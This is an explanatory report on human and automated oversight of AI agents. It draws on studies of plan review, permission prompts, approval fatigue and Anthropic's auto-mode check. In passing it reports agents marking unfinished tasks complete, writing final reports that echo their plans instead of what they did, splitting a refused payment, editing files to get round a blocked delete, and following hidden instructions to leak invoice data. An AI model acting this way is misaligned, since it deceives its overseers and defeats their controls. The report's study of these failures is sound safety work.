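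An agent given too little guidance has to guess, but too much guidance removes the benefit of delegating. Passi and Singh observed a laboratory where researchers testing agents on fruit-fly behaviour analysis argued about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt contained only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run because it used more tokens (the units of text a model processes).

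One of the researchers worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. That matters for a benchmark, but a company needn't mind giving its agent the answer if the answer is right. The drawback for the company is the work of writing everything down. A clerk who describes every supplier's habits in detail may spend longer on the instructions than the matching would have taken, but can reuse them the following week.

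### Four ways an agenda can fail

Baum and colleagues name four failures, according to where in the cycle the agenda stops having an effect.

| Failure | What goes wrong | With the invoice agent | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The principal writes an agenda that is incomplete or wrong for the job | The manager sets no limit on repeated small overcharges | Principal |
| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into something the agent can use | The settings page has a cap per payment but none per supplier, so the weekly limit has no effect | Provider |
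| Compliance | The agent does not behave as the agenda requires | The agent pays into a new bank account because an email asked it to | Provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda | The clerk skips the Friday review, or the software keeps too poor a record to review | Principal or provider |

The company has to tell these failures apart because their remedies differ, but one wrong payment can fit several rows. Suppose the agent splits a €7,000 invoice into two payments of €3,500 and nobody approves either. This is a compliance failure if the manager's limit clearly applied to whole invoices, and a specification failure if the manager wrote only "no more than €5,000 at a time", as in the sample above. It could also be a translation failure, if the manager's text was clear but the software enforced something narrower. To find out, someone has to compare the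 agenda, the settings in force that day and the trace, so the company should keep old versions of the agenda and settings.

Baum and colleagues consider compliance failures the best documented. They cite a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked live agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They infer that current systems probably do not let principals state their reasons properly, check behaviour against them and pass on revisions, and conclude that high-risk deployments should wait until they do. A catalogue shows that failures occur but not how often, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. The case for waiting is stronger where a single failure would be very harmful.

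### Whether the control is real

An obvious objection is that a written agenda, a review schedule and a history of revisions make a company look as if it controls its agent, whether or not these documents affect what the agent does. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and cite work by Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions that the person did not really control.

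They reply that their account makes empty oversight easier to recognise. A real agenda contains reasons that bear on hard cases, whereas a compliance document tends to be a flat list. Real inspection compares patterns of behaviour with those reasons instead of only filing records. They also hold the principal answerable for harm within her role, whether or not she went through the formalities. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion.

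Much of the objection remains after that concession, because somebody still has to look for the signs. But their definition of tracking suggests a fairly easy test. The manager could lower the price tolerance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent in a copy of the system and rerun last week's invoices. If invoices with differences between 1 and 2 per cent still go through, the tolerance in the agenda has no effect. Considerations are harder to test this way, though the manager could delete the line about small suppliers and see whether the agent answers their queries later.

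Baum and colleagues have not tested whether people who write agendas get better results than those who do not. Their questions for future research include how principals write agendas in practice and how well inspection works as the number of actions grows.

### Signed mandates

The manager's limits normally apply only inside the company's own systems. If someone hijacks the agent and orders goods elsewhere, the seller cannot know that the manager capped payments at €5,000. Agent payment protocols have a person sign the limits in advance so that the other parties to a payment can check them.

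Google launched one such protocol, AP2, with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes a purchase with no person present, which goes roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate, a digital document that contains limits on what it may buy and pay.
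2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the limits to the user, who approves and signs them. The mandate also contains a cryptographic key that ties it to this agent, and it should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent puts together a purchase, and the merchant sends back a signed record of the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase and presents it along with the open one.
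5. The merchant and the provider of the payment credentials check the purchase against the user's limits, again in ordinary code, and refuse it if any limit fails.

In the alternative mode, the user is present, sees the final purchase and signs it directly. This makes the user a gate for the purchase, whereas signing an open mandate is anticipatory oversight.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can sign, including the allowed payees, a range for each amount, a total budget, the payment dates and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. The budget check adds up earlier payments, so it would catch the series of €4,900 payments. The budget applies to the whole life of the mandate, so a weekly cap would need a new mandate each week.

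The same document contains an example of how translation can fail. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. Suppose a manager approves a limit of €5,000. If the manager enters 5000 and the system counts in cents, it will block every payment above €50. If a developer enters 500000 and the system counts in euros, it will allow payments of up to €500,000.

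A mandate can carry only limits that code can check, so it cannot include the line about small suppliers, and it does not show whether the goods arrived. AP2 also assumes that the seller provides a signed checkout, but a supplier who emails a PDF invoice does not provide one. Instead of adopting the protocol, the invoice agent's owners could more easily copy the idea and have the company's payment software check every payment against limits that the manager has signed.

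The standards are also still unsettled. In October, PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warned merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, since there probably won't be one. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is still developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports on an effort to make the existing protocols work together. Until that effort succeeds, a signed mandate protects a user only when the other parties support its format.

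### What a reader can catch in a plan

An agenda applies to every run. To see what the agent intends to do this Monday, the clerk can read the agent's plan before letting it start. The plan may show that the agent has misunderstood the goal, for example by listing every unpaid invoice instead of last week's. It may also lack a step, such as a check for duplicates, or put steps in the wrong order, such as paying first and asking the supplier afterwards. These errors are easy to fix at this point because the agent hasn't acted yet.

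Other errors appear only when the agent acts. The plan might include the correct step "match each invoice to its order", but the agent might then match the paper invoice to last year's order. A reviewer could not catch that error by reading the plan. The plan also cannot cover what the agent has yet to find out, such as how a supplier will explain the 20 extra boxes.

Some systems let the user edit the plan as well as read it. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, built an interface that showed the plan as numbered steps with sub-steps. Users could add, delete or rewrite steps, or split a step in two. Splitting mattered because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a step contained two actions, the agent could lose one of them.

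### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

He and colleagues used this interface to test whether it helps to involve people in planning, in execution, or in both. They divided 248 online participants into four groups of about 60. One group only watched the agent plan and act. A second could edit the plan. A third could not edit the plan but checked every action, and could approve it, give feedback or replace it with their own. The fourth could do both. Everyone worked on the same six tasks in a simulated environment. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had flaws.

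The table gives the percentage of runs in each group that ended with the correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Return flight booking | Sound | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
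| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

The averages do not differ significantly, so involving people did not reliably help. The individual tasks are more informative. In the currency task, the agent had put both trades into one step and carried out only one of them. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but people who joined only at the execution stage could not add the missing action. Even with editing, about nine in ten runs failed, though the tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step.

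In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not fit the request. Editing the plan did not correct this. Having people check the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent, but most of them still let the wrong itinerary through.

Editing also damaged plans that were already good. The alarm plan started with the top score of 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. After editing, its average score fell to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Some decline was likely because a perfect plan could not improve, but success also fell from 95 to 75 per cent, which is a large drop. Deleting a step was the most common button edit, and it removed all the sub-steps too. Participants asked for an undo function.

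Whether editing helps overall therefore depends on how often the plans are flawed. In the groups without a role in execution, editing gained 10 percentage points on the currency task and lost 20 on the alarm task. If every task were like one of these two, the gains and losses would cancel out only with two flawed plans for every sound one. The estimate is rough and uses the two clearest cases, but it suggests that routine editing is likely to do more harm the better an agent plans, which is a reason to leave a plan unchanged when the reader finds nothing wrong with it.

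People were also poor at telling which plans to trust. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each of the three flawed ones. Being able to edit the plans did not make people's trust more accurate. One participant found planning very hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People who took part in planning reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and had less confidence in the plans.

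Of 717 runs that had a top-scoring plan, 235 still went wrong. In about half of these, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the other failed runs, it did not produce a valid action at some step.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than today's, so these error rates are weak evidence about current agents. A current agent would be unlikely to lose a trade because two shared a step. The findings about people may last longer. Participants trusted flawed plans because the plans were orderly and covered most of the request, and newer models write more convincing plans. But the participants were paid online workers dealing with invented errands, and an accounts clerk who knows the suppliers might read a plan more critically.

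### Agents that depart from their plans

Agents don't always follow their plans, which limits the value of approving them. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions where they could recover both a stated plan and a log of the agent's actions, the agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of the stated steps.

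That figure could be too high, because the researchers used a language model to extract the steps from the agents' text. When they checked a sample by hand, about one extracted step in five was not in the text. The figure could also be too low, because they compared only broad types of action, such as reading or editing a file, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would count as having kept to its plan. The "plan" also included intentions that the agent announced partway through a session, so the figure is not the share of an approved plan that agents later dropped.

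Developers were no more likely to modify the agent's code afterwards when it had strayed further from its plan, and such changes were the only available measure of trouble. The estimated odds ratio was 1.00, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 1.35, so the study rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's argument from the 1980s that people use plans as a resource for acting and are not controlled by them. An agent that finds the amended order in its first search has good reason to skip the planned email to the supplier.

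A plan also has far fewer steps than the work it describes. The typical session had six planned steps but 59 actions, so most of what an agent does is detail that nobody could have approved in advance.

The agents' final reports can also mislead reviewers. When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The more it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). A clerk who approves a plan and later reads a matching report may conclude that everything went as agreed, when the match shows only that the two texts are similar. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews who treated the plan as a record of the work could have made the same mistake.

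The company can let the agent change its steps freely as long as it stays within the agenda. Most departures from the plan seem harmless, and stopping at every one would bring back the interruptions that planning was supposed to avoid. The agent can look in the warehouse log before the mailbox without telling anyone, but it has to ask the clerk before paying into a different bank account, even if the clerk approved a plan that included the payment.

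## During the run: approving individual actions

During a run, a person can allow or refuse individual actions. The agent's software shows them a permission prompt for a single action and carries out that action only if they allow it.

### How an approval gate works

Suppose the invoice agent has matched a €7,000 invoice for office chairs and wants to pay it. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment as a tool call, which specifies the supplier, the bank account and the amount. The software holds the call instead of carrying it out.
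2. The software compares the call with its rules. In the order that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes, deny rules come first and block an action unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person. No allow rule covers payments above €5,000.
3. The manager receives a prompt that describes the payment.
4. The manager allows or refuses it. Many products also offer to allow every similar action from then on.
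5. If the manager allows the payment, the software submits it and the agent moves on. If not, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and has to decide what to do instead.

Some products do not always wait for approval before running a tool call. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users mark a tool as "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

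The approval should also cover only the action the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the software check the call again if anything in it changes after approval. Otherwise an agent could get approval to pay €7,000 and then submit a payment of €70,000.

An agent that is told only "no" may try to get the same result another way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from coding agents. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, suggests that users should be able to refuse a single action or rule out a whole approach. For example, if the manager refuses to pay for the chairs because half of them arrived broken, but tells the agent only "no", it might try two payments of €3,500 instead.

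### What should trigger a prompt

The simplest rules name a tool. For example, the software might always ask before using the payment service and never before opening a PDF. Such rules are easy to understand, and ordinary code can enforce them, but they work badly for tools that can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt asking to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

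Rules can instead name a consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, whichever tool the agent uses. People without technical knowledge can understand these rules, but the software has to work out what each tool does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model read the descriptions of 120 tools and sort them by consequence. Based on that sorting, a rule that blocked one kind of consequence would have missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others.

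Yan also tested whether people benefit from writing such rules. 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of these excess actions. People who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence blocked 40 per cent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the run. They approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw.

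Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Some of the approvals also may not have been mistakes. Everyone in that group who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and a real traveller might well want the agent to do that. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that writing rules helps if nearly all of them are "ask".

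A rule can also depend on where the action is directed. When its own staff use Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI allows expected internet addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An equivalent rule for the invoice agent would require approval for payments to bank accounts that aren't on file. This rule produces few prompts, because most payments go to known accounts, and it covers a common kind of fraud, but it can't catch a problem with what the agent sends.

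Hossain and colleagues show this with an invoice example. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, and the request doesn't show that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

Companies can combine all of these, as the invoice agent's sample agenda does.

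The manager could answer prompts one at a time or approve a batch. A list of the day's payments interrupts the manager only once, and it shows ten payments of €4,900 to one supplier side by side. But one click releases everything, so the manager can easily miss a bad payment among forty good ones. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of once at the end, though that doesn't show they caught more errors. Batches suit payments fairly well because a few hours' delay rarely matters. They work less well when later steps depend on the action, since the agent has to wait or build on something the manager may refuse.

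### What the person sees

An approval prompt can contain the agent's account of the action, the raw arguments of the tool call, or both. An account such as "paying the chair supplier as agreed" is easy to read, but if the agent has misunderstood the agreement, its account will probably contain the same mistake. The arguments show what the software will do, but many people can't interpret them.

Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt. They divided 80 volunteers into groups of 20, and each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

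| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The description and exact arguments | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

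Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence (for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows) may have helped further, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People found the two detailed versions much more demanding than the short description.

The design relies on separate software, rather than the agent, for the statement of the consequence. This software records the agent's calls and tracks which files the agent made from which others. In a test with 120 unsafe actions, it detected 107, missed 7 and marked 6 as having too little evidence to judge. If it missed something, the person would read an incomplete prompt that looked complete.

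At 33 seconds per decision, the manager could answer the prompts for the week's ten large payments in under six minutes. Prompts this detailed are practical only when there are few of them.

### Approval fatigue

People who use coding agents see many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents.

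Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 per cent of requests were harmless. The contrast with plans is suggestive, but the two kinds of decision differ. Someone might reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they are unlikely to have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

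The data on permission rules is stronger evidence that people want to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Anthropic gives figures of 5 per cent for rules that allow any command and another 43 per cent for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of users with rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62 per cent of users had turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

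OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One person had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks disabled.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). The reports don't show how often agents damage files, because they include only cases that somebody chose to report.

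Software that learns from people's answers can make the problem worse. Cheng and Cheng suggest that a company may be able to automate decisions when people repeatedly approve similar actions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Before removing the approval prompt, a company could have someone carefully review a sample of the approved actions to check which it is.

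### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous action. It published the results in August 2026 to support making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

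Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked the command, while the automated check blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89 per cent). About 17 per cent of testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the person approved, while people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other figures follow from these:

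| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone would have blocked 937 commands (89.0 per cent). Also having a person answer every prompt would have raised that to 943 (89.6 per cent).

People added less than might be expected of even a weak reviewer. They blocked 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it caught. If people and the check had made their mistakes independently, people would have blocked 13.6 per cent of the missed commands, the same share as they blocked overall. That is about 16 commands, which would have brought the total to about 953.

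The most likely reason is that some dangerous commands look more ordinary than others, to both people and software. A command that deletes an entire disk is fairly easy to spot, but one that uploads a folder to a plausible-looking address is harder, because reading the same text a second time doesn't reveal who owns the address. Someone who knew that the company had never used that address could catch it. In practice, people might add even less than they did here, because they have less reason to read a command if they know software has already checked it.

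These numbers should be read with caution. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something and may not have known which files mattered. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent also compares different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been clicking quickly from the start.

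Still, only a very large correction would bring people close to 89 per cent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the study, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

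People do better in some other experiments. Yan's participants blocked 60 per cent of the excess actions when they approved everything individually, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused between 45 and 76 per cent of unsafe requests. Bad requests were far more common in these experiments (7 out of 18 and one in two, respectively) than in Anthropic's, where testers saw only one, often after dozens of harmless prompts. That is closer to what a user of a real agent faces. People probably look harder when they expect to find something, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

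### Harm in real sessions

The planted commands were artificial, so Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety software had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

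Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other level Anthropic tested. The rates across all sessions, flagged or not, are presumably much lower.

The cause of the gap is uncertain because users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they worked on riskier systems. The broad permission rules could also explain part of the gap. Rules such as the one that allows any Python program apply in manual mode but not in auto mode, so some harmful commands may have run in manual mode without a prompt. In that case, the users had already given up the chance to review those commands, and weren't approving them carelessly during the session. The grading model may also have made mistakes,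 but these would explain the gap only if they differed between the two modes.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With the checks off, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection in this test.

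### How often the check is wrong

A catch rate of 89 per cent means little unless we also know how many permitted actions the check blocks, because a check that blocked everything would catch 100 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* covers both measures and explains how the check works.

The software lets the agent do some things without a check: read files, edit files inside the project folder, and take actions covered by the user's narrower allow rules. For any other action, a model first gives a quick answer, "allow" or "block", with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is "block", the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The model's input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead to a wrong decision.

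The quick answer alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The second look reduced this to 0.4 per cent but also let more bad actions through. The full process missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Usually the model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The invoice agent's check could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the paper order" as permission to accept 20 extra boxes.

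Independent researchers got much worse results when they tested the check on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused those tasks with newer models and added banking and messaging tasks.

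| Test of Claude Code's check | Bad actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real use by Anthropic's employees | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ambiguous tasks, April 2026 (reviewed actions only) | 70% | 32% |
| Ambiguous tasks, November 2026 | 54% | 37% |
| Banking and messaging tasks, November 2026 | – | about 12% |

With 3,000 tool calls a week, the invoice agent would have 12 calls wrongly blocked at a rate of 0.4 per cent, and 360 at a rate of 12 per cent. The work of developers at an AI company is not very similar to that of an accounts office, so the company would have to measure its own rate.

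Ji and colleagues found that in April the check missed 81 per cent of the bad actions, counting those it never reviewed. Over a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the check does not review. When the usual command for deleting something was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying file instead. A gate on the invoice agent's payment tool would fail in the same way if the agent could edit the file of queued payments.

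Yang and colleagues also found why the checks did so badly on ambiguous tasks. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose checks together faced 143 out-of-scope actions. In 132 of these, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that it should delete only the user's own, a limit that no reviewer except the user could know.

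Adding a sentence that stated the permitted scope cut the share of these actions that the checks missed from between 67 and 92 per cent to between 8 and 26 per cent. Wrongful blocks fell to 2 or 3 per cent. With the scope stated, the agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so a manager's own instructions would probably help less. Even so, writing clear limits before a run seems to improve both the agents' behaviour and the checks.

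A more capable model did not make Claude Code's check reliable. When Yang and colleagues switched to one, the check missed 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions instead of 10. But the new model had refused to answer every time at the second stage, and the software counts a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks on the banking and messaging tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

### Screening everything and passing up a few

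Both companies now let software screen the agent's actions and bring in a person only for a few. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

OpenAI's version starts from a sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex can work without asking. According to OpenAI, a review takes place when the agent wants to leave that area, for example to reach a blocked internet address or edit a file elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

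- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After 4 of the 7 refusals, Codex found a safer alternative. In the other 3 cases it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have produced 720 prompts instead of 3. Someone who gets three has time to give each one ten minutes, though it's less certain that they will. In Yan's experiment, an automated check sent one group only 10 of the 18 actions, including all 7 excess ones. They blocked 54 per cent of the excess actions, no better than the 60 per cent for people who saw all 18. Eighteen prompts are too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't settle whether people would use the time saved to review the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that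 fewer prompts alone are not enough.

This design also has a gap, because the person sees only the actions that the check finds suspicious, and nobody sees the bad ones it allows. A company can partly close the gap by naming actions that always need a person's approval. Anthropic explains that Claude Code applies explicit "deny" and "ask" rules before the check. The invoice agent could have "ask" rules for new bank details and for payments above €5,000, with the check covering the rest.

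Anthropic recommends something similar. It now starts interactive sessions on every plan in auto mode, but warns in its documentation that the mode does not replace review for sensitive operations. The August article also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, because a classification-based check cannot remove all risk. This advice is consistent with an experiment in which people blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the check had missed, because the experiment tested people clicking through a stream of prompts. Anthropic's engineers concede that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

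An engineer who reviews one change to a live database may know that the last backup failed, which the check cannot detect. None of these studies measured how much such a reviewer catches, so the advice rests on a judgement about the stakes. Suppose one in 100 requests to pay into a new bank account is fraudulent and the check misses 11 per cent of the frauds. About one request in 900 then leads to a loss. The average loss per request is 22 cents for a €200 invoice and €55 for a €50,000 invoice, so only the larger invoice justifies a ten-minute phone call to the supplier.

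## During the run: answering questions, interrupting and taking over

An agent can carry out most of its actions without waiting for approval and still involve people during the run. It can ask someone a question when it is unsure. Someone can also watch the agent and interrupt it, or pause it and do part of the task by hand. This takes less of people's time than answering permission prompts, but it works only if the agent or the person notices in time that something needs attention.

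### When the agent should ask

The sample agenda tells the invoice agent to hand the clerk anything that the page doesn't cover. Taken literally, that would bury the clerk in trivial questions, so the agent needs a way to tell which ones are worth asking. A simple rule compares what the answer is likely to save with what the interruption costs:

> Ask if: probability of error × loss × chance that the answer prevents the loss > cost of interrupting

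Suppose the clerk's time costs €30 an hour, answering a question takes four minutes, and getting back to other work takes six. Each question then costs €5. The table applies the rule to invented figures.

| What the agent is unsure about | Probability that its guess is wrong | Loss if wrong | Chance that the answer prevents it | Value of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay for 20 extra boxes at €25 each | 30% | €500 | 80% | €120 | Yes |
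| Whether to pay a new €4 delivery charge once | 50% | €4 | 90% | €1.80 | No |
| Whether to pay the same charge weekly for a year | 50% | €200 | 90% | €90 | Yes |
| Which budget a software licence belongs to (asking the clerk) | 40% | €30 | 10% | €1.20 | No |
| The same question (asking the accountant) | 40% | €30 | 90% | €10.80 | Yes |

The figures can be rough. An estimated loss of €500 is too high if the office will eventually use the extra paper, but asking would still be worthwhile if the loss were €50.

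One answer about the delivery charge settles this week's invoice and every later one, so the agent should count the savings on all of them when it decides whether to ask. This week's invoice alone wouldn't justify the question. The clerk can then add the answer to the agenda.

The answer to the licence question depends on who is asked. Some products send every question to the same person. According to Microsoft's documentation, its computer-using agents ask the person the organisation has named in the settings. If that person is the clerk, the agent will get a poor answer about budgets, or none.

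Asking several questions together is cheaper because the clerk has to return to other work only once. Five separate questions take 50 minutes and cost €25, while five asked together at four o'clock take 26 minutes and cost €13. The agent can usually work on other invoices while it waits for answers.

The rule's weak point is that the agent has to estimate the probability of error. If it puts the chance of a mistake about the boxes at 1 per cent instead of 30, the value of asking falls to €4 and the agent pays without asking. Because an agent that is confidently wrong never asks, the manager still needs to fix some escalation conditions in advance. The company can also compare the agent's estimates with the clerk's decisions, as long as it includes some cases where the agent didn't ask.

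### Experiments with simulated users

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype built at Microsoft in which a lead agent assigns steps to other agents or to the user. It is instructed to do its best with the other agents first and to turn to the user for clarification or when it is stuck. The researchers arrived at the wording of this rule by trying the system out informally, because they had no data showing when an interruption would have been right.

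They then measured how much a user's help improved the agents' performance on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, working with files and some calculation. A language model without tools simulated the user. In one version, this was o4-mini, a stronger model than the GPT-4o running the agents. In the other, it was also GPT-4o, but with notes on how a person had solved each question.

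| Who helped | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Requests in each such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | – | – |
| A stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| The same model with notes on the task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The user with the notes helped more than the more intelligent one, which fits the idea that a person contributes most by knowing something the agent can't find out. The notes were unusually good, though. They described a full solution, which is much more than a clerk knows from remembering a phone call about paper supplies. The simulated user also gave the answer away in about 6 per cent of the tasks where the agent produced one.

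The agent's questions can explain at most about half of the rise in success of over 20 percentage points. It asked questions in only 10 per cent of tasks, so the answers can have turned failure into success in at most about 10 per cent. The rest of the gain must have come from the simulated user's other help. The simulated user also commented on the plan before each run, and it supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, where the agent had none to offer. The same holds for the stronger model, where success rose by 12 points and the agent asked in only 4.3 per cent of tasks.

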